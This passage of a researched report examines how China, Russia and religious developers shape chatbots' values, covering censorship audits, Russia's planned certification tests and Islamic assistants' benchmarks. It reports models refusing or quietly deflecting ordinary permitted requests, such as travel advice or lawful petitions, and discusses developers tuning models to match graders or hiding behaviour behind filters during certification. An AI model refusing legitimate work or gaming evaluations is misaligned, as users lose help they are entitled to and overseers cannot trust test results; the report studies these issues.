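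So the refusals resemble Chinese censorship more than generic caution, but they do not follow the text of the law very closely. Article 4 does not prohibit a lawful petition in support of the government. A company might still refuse to help with one if it expects to be punished for letting something through but not for blocking too much. Liu and colleagues consider this kind of caution a possible cause, along with training text and safety training that has spread to related subjects. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

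Chinese law may not fully explain the Chinese models' refusals, because American models, whose developers it does not govern, also refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none of those set in other real countries. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes American models that often refuse to criticise Xi Jinping, and Fortune (2026) reported no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them. One possible reason for the refusals is the danger to the user, who might be arrested for organising a strike in China. If this reason applies equally to Chinese models, it would account for a little over a third of their 62-point gap.

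### Refusals before and after the rule

If the law causes refusals, models from before the law should refuse less. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) tested one such model. The study compared four Chinese models, BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, with five American ones: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2. Pan and Xu tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the others in 2023.

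Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions in June 2023, drawing on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They normally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

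The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was less consistent for accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was around 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Other answers were slanted rather than false. A Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship by stating that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law", without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

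Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than regulation. Decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese web, so if training text were the main cause, the same model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models refused more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu also picked out 30 less sensitive questions, and the Chinese models behaved much more like the American ones on these. Poor technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, because a poor model should do badly on both sets of questions.

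The 30 less sensitive questions are less useful for ruling out training text as the cause of worse answers to the other 115. Pan and Xu confirmed that a question was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about it, so a model could learn about these subjects from the Chinese web. A model whose training text contained nothing about the other 115 would do worse on them even if no regulator existed.

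The way they counted refusals adds to the problem. They searched short replies for stock phrases, including "I do not know" as well as "I cannot", so an honest admission of ignorance would have counted as a refusal. This could explain some of BaiChuan's 60%, but probably not much.

The version of ChatGLM tested predated the Interim Measures, and it refused least of the four Chinese models. The American models changed little between the earlier and later releases. This pattern is what one would expect if the law increased refusals, but it rests on a single early Chinese model. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness just as well, and they do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

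### Scores from the US government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute NIST, measures how often models agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

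In November 2025 the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Its Chinese result was level with that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the centre had tested. Because the questions had changed, these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

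The centre has a stake in such results. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and working to ensure US dominance of international standards. The benchmark reflects that role by checking only for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it would not detect an American model repeating an American official line.

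An interest in the result does not make it wrong, and Pan and Xu found a gap in the same direction using different questions. The centre has also published findings that do little to support Lutnick's case. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "relatively uncensored" in English, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

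The scores provide little evidence about what causes these answers. TechRepublic mentions that the weights run locally, which suggests that the talking points in the DeepSeek models' answers came from training text or fine-tuning rather than the company's own output filter. A model trained on a lot of Chinese state media would probably repeat that media's positions, and do so more often in Chinese, whether or not a regulator had tested it.

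### How much the law explains

The most direct evidence that regulation changes Chinese models comes from the regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China ran a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025. It said in its report on the Beijing results, which Pan and Xu quote, that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu also cite the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, which described how special teams from the regulator audited models' answers to political questions. Officials thus influenced both the training data and the filters, though nobody has measured how many refusals these changes added.

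Company caution is compatible with this explanation. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions near the site praise Mao Zedong. No rule forbids advice on visiting the Great Wall, but a developer who keeps a long keyword list to satisfy officials will block some harmless questions. The law would then have caused a refusal it does not require. Most of the excess that Liu and colleagues found, such as the refusals to help the government's supporters, could have arisen in the same way.

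Training text is a more serious rival explanation, because its effects could outlast the law. The state shaped that text too, by censoring the Chinese web for decades, but repealing Article 4 would not restore the missing pages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that tells sanitised Chinese text from unsanitised text with 91% accuracy, and reports signs of censorship in every model evaluated. Missing text best explains answers like the one that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, but it does not explain Kimi's refusals well, because Kimi could plan a petition and declined only when the cities were Chinese.

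Safety training probably contributes too, since the American models refused some questions, but it does not explain why the Chinese models' gap was nearly three times as large.

A cleaner test would compare two versions of one company's model, but none of these audits had such a pair. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the mainland public, so a Chinese company could lawfully offer a less restricted version abroad. If both versions were trained on the same text and only the mainland one refused to answer, the training text could not explain the refusal. Comparing a model with a copy from before its political fine-tuning would serve the same purpose.

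### The newest models

The most recent Chinese models in these audits are Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, which Liu and colleagues tested for their September 2026 paper. The models refused 86% of requests for help with political activity in China, and there is no sign that the pattern is weakening, at least for requests of this kind. But nobody has put the same questions to successive generations of models, so the existing figures are weak evidence of change over time.

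Two teams questioned DeepSeek's models in Chinese in 2025. Pan and Xu recorded a refusal rate of about 36%, while Qiu and colleagues recorded 1.9%. Pan and Xu counted polite apologies as refusals, but Qiu and colleagues counted only error messages and blank replies. Qiu's team would have classed an apology that didn't mention the topic as off-topic, a category that made up 11% of answers. The questions also differed. Pan and Xu often asked about dissidents and protests, while Qiu's team invited comments on a much wider range of news.

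CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, yet the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested, including a later Kimi, together refused most English requests about China. CAISI asked questions and looked for talking points in the answers, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with writing and organising. Both findings may be right, because a model can answer questions about Chinese history fairly frankly and still refuse to draft a petition.

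Some evidence suggests that evasion is taking less visible forms. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models deflected 23% of the political requests, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. The coding of the Chinese answers is still preliminary. An audit that counted only outright refusals would miss these deflections, and users might not recognise them as refusals. But R1 was already changing the subject in early 2025, and there is no earlier figure to show whether deflection has become more common.

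CAISI has mostly turned from censorship to other questions in 2026, and three of its evaluations from that year give no censorship score. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards against misuse, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

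## Russia: certifying models against traditional values

China tests chatbots before they reach the public, whereas Russia's AI law leaves most chatbots alone and offers a special status to developers who want the state's support. President Vladimir Putin signed the law, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies", on 26 July 2026. Developers can apply to have a model recognised as "sovereign" or "national". A model gets either status only if the state confirms that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

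The law covers large foundation models. According to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, a model qualifies if it has at least one billion parameters, is used for many different tasks, and serves as a basis for other software. The models businesses use today start at about three billion parameters, according to *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by another law firm, Denuo. Almost any general chatbot is therefore large enough to qualify, while a shop's recommendation system falls outside the law.

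In both categories, the developer must be a Russian company. The state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control more than half of its votes, so a foreign partner can hold a minority stake. The developer must process users' requests and store data in data centres located in Russia and owned by a Russian entity.

The developer of a sovereign model must also carry out every stage of development itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components, even a complete model such as Alibaba's Qwen, if they have an open-source licence and the Russian developer controls the national model's essential characteristics. An industry source quoted in Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) said that the model from Sberbank, the state-controlled bank behind GigaChat, fits the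 sovereign category and the model from the technology company Yandex fits the national one. A national model built on Qwen might inherit Qwen's reluctance to discuss Chinese politics, and whoever checks it for Russian values would have no particular reason to look for that.

Certification is voluntary, but according to the technology site SecurityLab, developers of certified models can expect preference in state purchasing, access to data from government systems, and early use of their models in some sectors, probably starting with education and public services. The government may also reserve whole sectors for certified models. Developers who don't apply could lose schools and ministries as customers.

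The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the rules on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector for these models, other models already in use there on 1 March 2027 may stay until 1 September 2032, provided their data remain in Russia, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The authorities have not yet set any penalties.

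### What the government dropped from the March draft

The Ministry of Digital Development held a consultation on a much broader bill from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* (2026). www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026) reported that only Russian citizens and companies could have built sovereign and national models under the draft, using data from Russian sources. A third category, "trusted" models, was intended for government and critical infrastructure. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026) describes the formal security checks that federal bodies would have run on these models. The draft would also have allowed the government to ban foreign AI services.

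Russian companies objected that the bill would raise costs, slow down new products and drive development abroad. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, they also pointed out that no existing Russian model met all the criteria for sovereignty, because all of them used foreign components and open datasets. Many Russian services run on open foreign models such as DeepSeek, so a ban would have shut down working products. A presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright.

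The government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13. It removed the trusted category, the requirement for Russian data and Russian citizens, and the powers over foreign models. Denuo attributes the removal of the trusted category and the foreign ban to the council's criticism, but the companies' objections probably mattered at least as much in the case of the ban. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that businesses would remain free to choose their technology. The government kept the reference to traditional values, although it had also drawn questions.

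Dropping the data requirement moved the mandate from pretraining to the model's answers. A model trained only on Russian sources would have picked up their omissions as well as their facts. A developer can now train on the open internet and then adjust the model with fine-tuning or an output filter, as long as the answers pass.

### Turning a value into a test question

SecurityLab reports that officials plan to use the list of values in presidential decree No. 809 of November 2022 rather than write a new one for AI. The decree names seventeen values: life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, civic spirit, service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate, high moral ideals, a strong family, creative labour, the priority of the spiritual over the material, humanism, mercy, justice, collectivism, mutual aid and mutual respect, historical memory and the continuity of generations,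 and the unity of the peoples of Russia.

Most of the traditional values on Russia's list would be uncontroversial in any country. Every chatbot now on the market, including American ones, would pass a test that asked whether mercy is good. Models would get different results only when two of the values conflict, or when an assessor has a particular interpretation of one in mind.

Testing a chatbot against a value such as "historical memory and the continuity of generations" requires a question, a reference answer and a scoring rule. The question might be: "My great-grandfather was shot in 1937. What should I tell my children about him?" One chatbot might advise the parent to explain that the Soviet state executed him, along with hundreds of thousands of others, and to look for his case file. Another might suggest saying that those were hard times and focusing on the relatives who fought in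 the war.

An assessor who takes historical memory to mean remembering what happened to one's family will prefer the first answer. One who reads it together with patriotism may prefer the second, and mark the first down for presenting the state as a criminal. The decree's list supports either choice, so whoever writes the reference answer has to make a political decision, and the developer receives the result as a score.

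The scoring rule could fail only answers that reject the value outright, such as advice to forget executed relatives because they no longer matter. Assessors would agree much more often, but nearly every model would pass because hardly any chatbot gives that advice. A stricter test would separate the models better, but the results would depend largely on the assessors' own views.

According to SecurityLab, the main unsolved question is how to turn civic spirit, justice and historical memory into measurable criteria. Russian experts want a single set of prompts, reproducible results and retesting after each update. The trade site Sostav reported in August that specialists contrasted values with mathematics and programming, where a task can have one right answer.

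The other half of the check, compliance with Russian law, is easier to assess and may have more effect on what chatbots say. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) notes that existing laws already restrict speech about the war in Ukraine, "extremism" and "foreign agents". An assessor can compare an answer with statutes and court rulings, which makes the scoring more consistent but does not make the official account of the war any more accurate.

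### The draft procedure

On 9 October, Tatiana Matveeva, who heads the presidential department for communications technology, told a forum that officials were still drafting the rules on values, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The ministry put its package of by-laws out for public consultation in late November. The published verification procedure is therefore still a draft, and the government plans to bring it into force on 1 March 2027.

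The independent channel TV Rain described the draft on 30 November. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would examine the models with federal funding. Developers would disclose the architecture and number of parameters, confirm that their servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API. The institute would give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as graders.

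Automated grading makes a large test affordable, but adds a source of error. On a 1,000-task test with a pass mark of 95%, for example, a model whose answers all conform to the values as the experts understand them would score 92% and fail if the grader wrongly rejected 8% of its answers. Its developer would have reason to train it to imitate the wording of the reference answers, which the grader is most likely to accept. Somebody also has to decide whether the grader reflects the right values.

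A developer who provides access through the programming interface can place a filter between the model and the interface, so the institute might certify a filter together with a model that would answer quite differently without it. Under the plan discussed in August, developers would have described their filters, and laboratories would have tried to get around them with malicious instructions. At least some officials seem to have filters in mind. In April, Deputy Minister of Digital Development Alexander Shoitov said that AI should have censorship mechanisms at both the input and the output.

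The plans for who would test the models and who would make the final decision also changed between August and November. In August the technology site CNews, citing the newspaper *Vedomosti*, reported an agreement that several independent laboratories would do the testing, rather than a single appointed body. The November draft names one state institute, although Sostav reports that the ministry calls it an independent laboratory. Under the August plan, the ministry would also have made the final decision. Under the November draft, it checks the application and sends it to the security agencies for approval. A government commission then decides, and the model enters a public register.

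The sharpest dispute was over whether to keep the test questions secret. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, wanted them closed so that developers could not prepare their models for them, while companies wanted to see them to test models during development. Yandex told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the content should be open, and denied press reports that it had designed the test. One proposed compromise was an open set of questions for practice and a closed set for the final examination, on the same topics but with different wording.

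The FSB's worry is reasonable, since a developer can fine-tune a model on published questions until it gives the right answers. But if the questions are secret, citizens can't find out what the state means by justice. In an unsigned editorial, the political news site APN objected that the FSB has no authority to define traditional values, let alone in secret, and that civilian bodies should approve a fully public test. The November draft is closer to the companies' position, since it would have the tasks published, and updated at most once a year.

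### Russian models before the law

Russian chatbots were avoiding politics well before anyone proposed to certify them. Noels and colleagues at Ghent University compared what 14 models say about political figures. They distinguished hard censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from soft censorship, in which it answers but leaves out or plays down important facts. The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* (2025) reports that YandexGPT and GigaChat showed the most political censorship of the 14, ahead of the Chinese models. The two Russian models often replied that they could not discuss a topic or suggested looking elsewhere. The Atlantic Council also describes their censorship as mainly hard.

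A low rate of soft censorship would be hard to interpret in models like these, because when a model refuses a question, there is no answer to check for omissions. The study appeared in 2025, more than a year before Putin signed the law, so certification cannot have caused its results. Older speech laws and the companies' own caution are more likely causes.

Certification could change how these models avoid a subject, depending on how the Russian graders treat refusals. China's published rules for question banks limit how often a model may refuse. If the Russian graders count refusals as harmless, models that refuse as they did in 2025 will pass. If answers have to match a reference answer, "I can't discuss that" will fail, and developers will have to replace it with something the graders accept. Users who ask about a subject such as the war in Ukraine would then get a slanted or false answer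 instead of an open refusal.

### Whose values

Putin gave the official argument at an AI conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026. According to Vesti, the state broadcaster's site, he said that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of users and shapes what those users value. He concluded that Russia must set its own standards for how its models behave. The newspaper Kommersant adds that he urged public bodies, scientific institutions and the arts to digitise more material for training, and called this a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking". The government had dropped the Russian-data rule as a legal requirement, but Putin was still encouraging the use of Russian data.

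Other officials had made similar claims earlier. In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that GigaChat and ChatGPT understood good and evil differently. In July 2025 Sergei Glazyev, secretary of the Union State of Russia and Belarus, announced a joint AI system based on traditional values, which he said would provide "objective information" and protect young people from manipulation by American and Chinese models. According to The Moscow Times, he also claimed tests had shown a prominent Western chatbot glorifying fascism, but gave no evidence.

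Part of this argument is sound. Models pick up assumptions from their training text and from the people who rate their answers, and a country whose schools rely on foreign chatbots has reason to care which assumptions those are. But if the danger is unnoticed influence on millions of people, a certified model poses it too. Users would know that the model had passed, and might learn more from the published tasks, but they still could not see from a particular answer what the developer had changed to get the certificate.

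Critics doubt that protecting users is the aim. The Atlantic Council notes that the Kremlin has used the language of traditional values to justify repression and the war against Ukraine, and that the 2022 decree names the United States and other "unfriendly countries" as threats to those values. It expects that developers will go beyond what the rules require, by refusing more requests or defaulting to official terminology. In Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values”* (2026), the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva traces the policy to a military doctrine that treats the formation of values as a battlefield, and interprets the March draft as the doctrine's latest application. The bill's later history complicates her account. The government gave up its power to ban foreign models because companies complained, which it would hardly have done if that doctrine were its main guide,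 though it did keep the values check.

### Selling adapted models abroad

The law makes promoting Russian AI abroad a national goal, which Sberbank was already doing before the law passed. In June 2026 the bank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters that it was focusing on countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want a national AI system but can't afford to develop one. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models, but said they would cost less, could be adapted locally and would meet the needs of the state.

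Sberbank can let a foreign government, which has little use for a certificate of traditional Russian values, replace those values with its own list. This could be an improvement for a country whose language and history American models handle badly. But the Atlantic Council warns that an authoritarian buyer could use the same ability to suppress opposition material, require official terminology in answers about history, or flag users who ask sensitive questions.

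The buyer might also gain less independence than it expected. The Atlantic Council notes that the law does not specify whether a foreign government would receive a copy of the model to run and modify or only access to a service in Russia, nor who would control the filters and updates. If the service ran in Russia, its users could be subject to Russian surveillance law. Sberbank itself depends on foreign hardware and said in May 2026 that it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat.

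## Religious chatbots: Islamic values in national models and assistants bound to doctrine

Saudi Arabia and Qatar also have national models whose developers say they will reflect particular values, some of them religious. These developers interpret the values themselves during training, whereas Russia plans to have an institute examine finished models. Other assistants are meant to answer from the texts of a single religious tradition, and believers choose them for that reason.

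### Humain Chat and ALLaM

Humain Chat is a general assistant that people can ask about the weather or homework as well as prayer. Its owner, Humain, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. When Humain launched the app in August 2025, at first only in Saudi Arabia, it advertised the underlying model, ALLaM 34B, as "Fluent in Islamic Culture, Values and Heritage" (HUMAIN, 2025).

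ALLaM started as a government project at the Saudi Data and AI Authority. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*, Humain took over the name and the project in May 2025 and trained the 34-billion-parameter model from scratch. Most of the authority's earlier versions were based on Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

In its launch statement, the company attributes the model's religious character to more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators who helped refine it. The company says they achieved "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance", but does not define the phrase. The statement does not say which school of Islamic law the experts followed or what the evaluators scored.

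*ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of the earlier versions in more detail. The models were meant to support "the cultural values of the Arabic-speaking world", but the paper names no doctrine. Despite this cultural aim, half of the Arabic text used for pretraining was machine-translated from English sources, including Wikipedia and books, because Arabic text is scarce online.

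The team trained values into the model more directly during fine-tuning. It collected 25,854 examples in Arabic and English, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The prompts covered subjects including religions, ethical dilemmas, Middle Eastern culture and human rights, and people checked every preferred answer. Training then made the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

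If a prompt asked whether to take out a mortgage, a reviewer might prefer an answer that compares interest rates, one that also says most Muslim scholars forbid interest, or one that tells the user not to borrow because interest is a sin. Each preference would train the model to answer such questions differently. Bari and colleagues list the subjects of the prompts but don't report which answers the reviewers preferred on questions like this one.

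Outside tests have not assessed the company's claim about Islamic values. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) put 23 prompts to Humain Chat five times each and had three American models score the answers from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.77 for knowledge, 4.54 for safety and 4.21 for Arabic dialects. The seven categories did not include religion.

*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter ALLaM model, older and much smaller than Humain's larger one, on IslamTrust, a set of 406 multiple-choice questions on ethical principles that Muslims broadly agree on. ALLaM-7B chose the right answer 57.4% of the time, while GPT-5, an American model with no religious mandate, did so 95.2% of the time. The testers work on a rival Arabic system, and Humain's larger model would probably do better.

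The largest general models can already explain what Islamic ethics recommends when asked, so this ability does not set a model like Humain's apart. Religious alignment matters more when nobody has asked for a religious view. If a user asks whether to move in with a girlfriend, a model may be able to explain the Islamic position but not base its answer on it. Humain seems to promise that its model will answer from an Islamic position by default, which IslamTrust does not measure.

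In September 2026, Humain unveiled its newest model, humain-m3, a 428-billion-parameter Arabic model commissioned with the Chinese developer MiniMax (Middle East AI News, 2026). Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* describes it as built on MiniMax's open-source line. Like a Russian model built on Qwen, humain-m3 may have inherited a reluctance to discuss Chinese politics. GDN Online reported that Humain would release the weights only after safety training and alignment, so the work of fitting the model to Saudi expectations was unfinished at launch.

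### Fanar and NurAI

Qatar's communications ministry sponsored the first version of Fanar, and the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, built it, according to *Fanar* (2025). *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) argues that owning the whole system allows "alignment with national values". It also claims that the project depends on no external AI provider, although the team built the main model by further training Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. Qatar can run that model without Google's permission, but the model keeps much of what it learned from text Google chose.

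Fanar uses a classifier to send questions about Islam to Fanar-Sadiq, a specialised system that answers from religious texts, and all other questions to a general assistant. In tests, the classifier missed about 8% of the Islamic questions, which would have gone to the general assistant.

A filter called FanarGuard then checks both the users' questions and the answers. Its developers trained it on 468,000 exchanges that annotators had rated for harmlessness and, separately, for cultural alignment. The second rating makes it more than a safety filter, since a guide to pairing wine with dinner might score well on harmlessness but badly on cultural alignment. FanarGuard is also better documented than Humain's mandate, since at least its two rating scales are public.

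In Malaysia, the listed company Zetrix AI launched NurAI in August 2025 and markets it as a model aligned with Shariah, or Islamic law. Like "Islamic values", the label does not specify which scholars' reading of the law applies, and Sunni Islam has four recognised schools of law and no central authority to choose between them.

### Answering from approved texts

Assistants that serve a single tradition usually rely on retrieval. Magisterium AI, from the company Longbeard, answers questions about Catholicism from a collection of Church documents and cites them. Ansari, a volunteer-style open-source project, does the same for Sunni Islam. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) report in *Ansari* that the assistant has handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages since June 2023.

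These tools address the risk that a chatbot will invent religious teachings. A general chatbot can make up a hadith (a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did), and a believer may then act on it. Kadous and colleagues found that in mid-2025 ChatGPT was still telling users to wash their knees before prayer, which no Islamic source recommends.

Suppose a user writes to Ansari: "My brother has died. He had no wife or children, and our parents are dead, but our father's father is alive. How do we divide his 120,000 riyals?" Ansari would handle the question like this:

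1. The app sends the question to a language model, currently Google's Gemini, together with the system prompt and descriptions of four search tools. The tools cover the Qur'an, collections of hadith, an 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law, and commentary on the Qur'an.
2. The model decides whether to search. Here it would probably look in the legal encyclopedia for grandfathers who inherit alongside brothers.
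3. The search service returns passages with their references. For a hadith these include the collection, the number and a grade for how reliable scholars consider it.
4. The model reads the passages and may search again, for example for the Qur'an's verses on inheritance. After ten searches it has to write an answer with what it has found.
5. The model writes the answer and attaches the citations, so that the user can look them up.

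Kadous and colleagues call the collection of texts the boundary of what Ansari may assert. But this boundary depends partly on the model following an instruction, and the model can answer without searching the texts or misread what it finds. About 65% of Ansari's answers cite primary sources that the user can check. Many of the others may be greetings or drafts that need no citation.

Fanar-Sadiq gives the model less freedom. It sorts questions into nine types and sends each type to a different tool. It sorted 90.1% of 700 test questions correctly. When a user asks for a verse of the Qur'an, the system copies it from a database instead of letting the model write it from memory. An ordinary program, rather than the model, calculates inheritance shares and zakat, the alms that Muslims owe each year.

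In both systems, most of the doctrine is in the texts and instructions, which makes it easy to replace. Ansari has run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in turn while keeping the same religious doctrine. The project publishes its system prompt, which defines Ansari as an assistant in the Sunni tradition, requires it to cite only what it has retrieved, and bars it from attributing a ruling to a scholar without a reference.

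### When the Sunni schools disagree

The question about the 120,000 riyals has two answers. The Qur'an sets out shares for parents and siblings but does not explicitly settle what happens when a grandfather and a brother survive together. The Hanafi school treats the grandfather like a father, who would exclude the brother. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools reason that both men are related to the dead man through his father, so they let them share.

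| School | Grandfather | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 120,000 | 0 |
| Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali | 60,000 | 60,000 |

A chatbot that presented either row as "the Islamic rule" would be wrong about Islam, even if it cited a genuine source, and it could cost one of the relatives 60,000 riyals. For disputed inheritance cases, Fanar-Sadiq's calculator returns more than one distribution, such as the Hanafi one and the majority one. Its developers caution that it may not cover every school or dispute.

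Ansari relies for this on its system prompt, which instructs the model to present the main positions objectively, emphasise consensus, avoid declaring one legitimate position correct, and not promote minority opinions as mainstream. The last instruction is hard to apply here because only one of the four schools, the Hanafi, holds the Hanafi view, but that school has the most followers. Whether "minority" is measured by schools or by believers affects which answer the model gives first and how much space the other gets.

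A model instructed to be even-handed may still favour one school of Islamic law. A public leaderboard for *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test with 10,013 multiple-choice questions, measures which school a model favours on legal questions. Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school, which would help the brother in the inheritance case. None of the rules that Kadous and colleagues describe require this lean, which could come from the encyclopedia, the search service or Gemini's training.

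### Who marks the answers

Tests of doctrinal knowledge run into the same problem, because somebody has to write the answer key. These are the percentages of correct answers that Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues report for four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | ALLaM-7B | Fanar-27B alone | Fanar-Sadiq | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IslamTrust (agreed ethical principles) | 57.4 | 83.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
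| IslamicFaithQA (short factual answers) | 42.7 | 48.2 | 65.4 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| FatwaQA (rulings, mostly on finance) | 31.5 | 44.5 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| QIAS (inheritance) | 52.4 | 63.5 | 72.2 | 93.0 | 94.5 |

Fanar-Sadiq uses Fanar as its language model, so comparing it with Fanar alone best shows the effect of the added texts and tools, which raised scores by 9 to 21 percentage points. They did not always make up for a weaker model. Fanar-Sadiq did far worse than GPT-5 on inheritance, despite having a dedicated calculator. Its developers suspect that it often computed the right shares but failed to match them to one of the multiple-choice options.

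GPT-4.1, an American model, graded the answers in IslamicFaithQA and FatwaQA against reference answers. As with Russia's planned test of values, the reference answer matters more than the grader. If the reference for the inheritance question gave each man 60,000 riyals, an accurate Hanafi answer would fail regardless of who graded it. IslamicFaithQA allows one reference answer per question, so it works best where Muslims agree. Another test, FiqhQA, avoids some of this problem because, according to *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), it sorts its rulings by the four Sunni schools.

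The broadest test of legal reasoning is *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), with 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts and seven schools. The benchmark's developers tested Ansari themselves, which makes the result more independent than most. Ansari answered 64.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.7% for GPT-5 and 65.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With this many questions, differences this small could be due to chance. Surprisingly, retrieval did not reduce hallucination on this test, with a rate of 21.4% for Ansari and 21.3% for GPT-5.

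Ansari did much better on questions with a false premise. One such question might be, "Since washing the knees is part of ablution, should I do it before or after my feet?" Ansari challenged 96.1% of these premises, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5. Six of the nine general models in the original study accepted misleading premises more than 40% of the time. So an assistant bound to doctrine can be harder to mislead about that doctrine, even if it reasons about the law no better than a general model.

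Kadous and colleagues' own figures look better than the outside ones. People rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions during Ramadan and found no hallucinations, which the team calls the most important number for the project. But a system that hallucinated in 8% of its answers would have about a one in seventeen chance of answering all 34 without a hallucination. The questions were probably also easier than those in *IslamicLegalBench*.

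Christian organisations have made their own tests. The Keller Center, an American evangelical institute, had theologians assess chatbots' answers to common questions about Christianity, and Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, scores models from a Christian viewpoint. The choice of judges matters, as it does for answers on Islamic law. Evangelical and Catholic theologians would largely agree on an answer about the resurrection, but they could give very different marks to the same answer about the authority of the Pope. Anyone who publishes a score for "Christian" accuracy therefore needs to say which Christians set the standard.

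### "According to this tradition"

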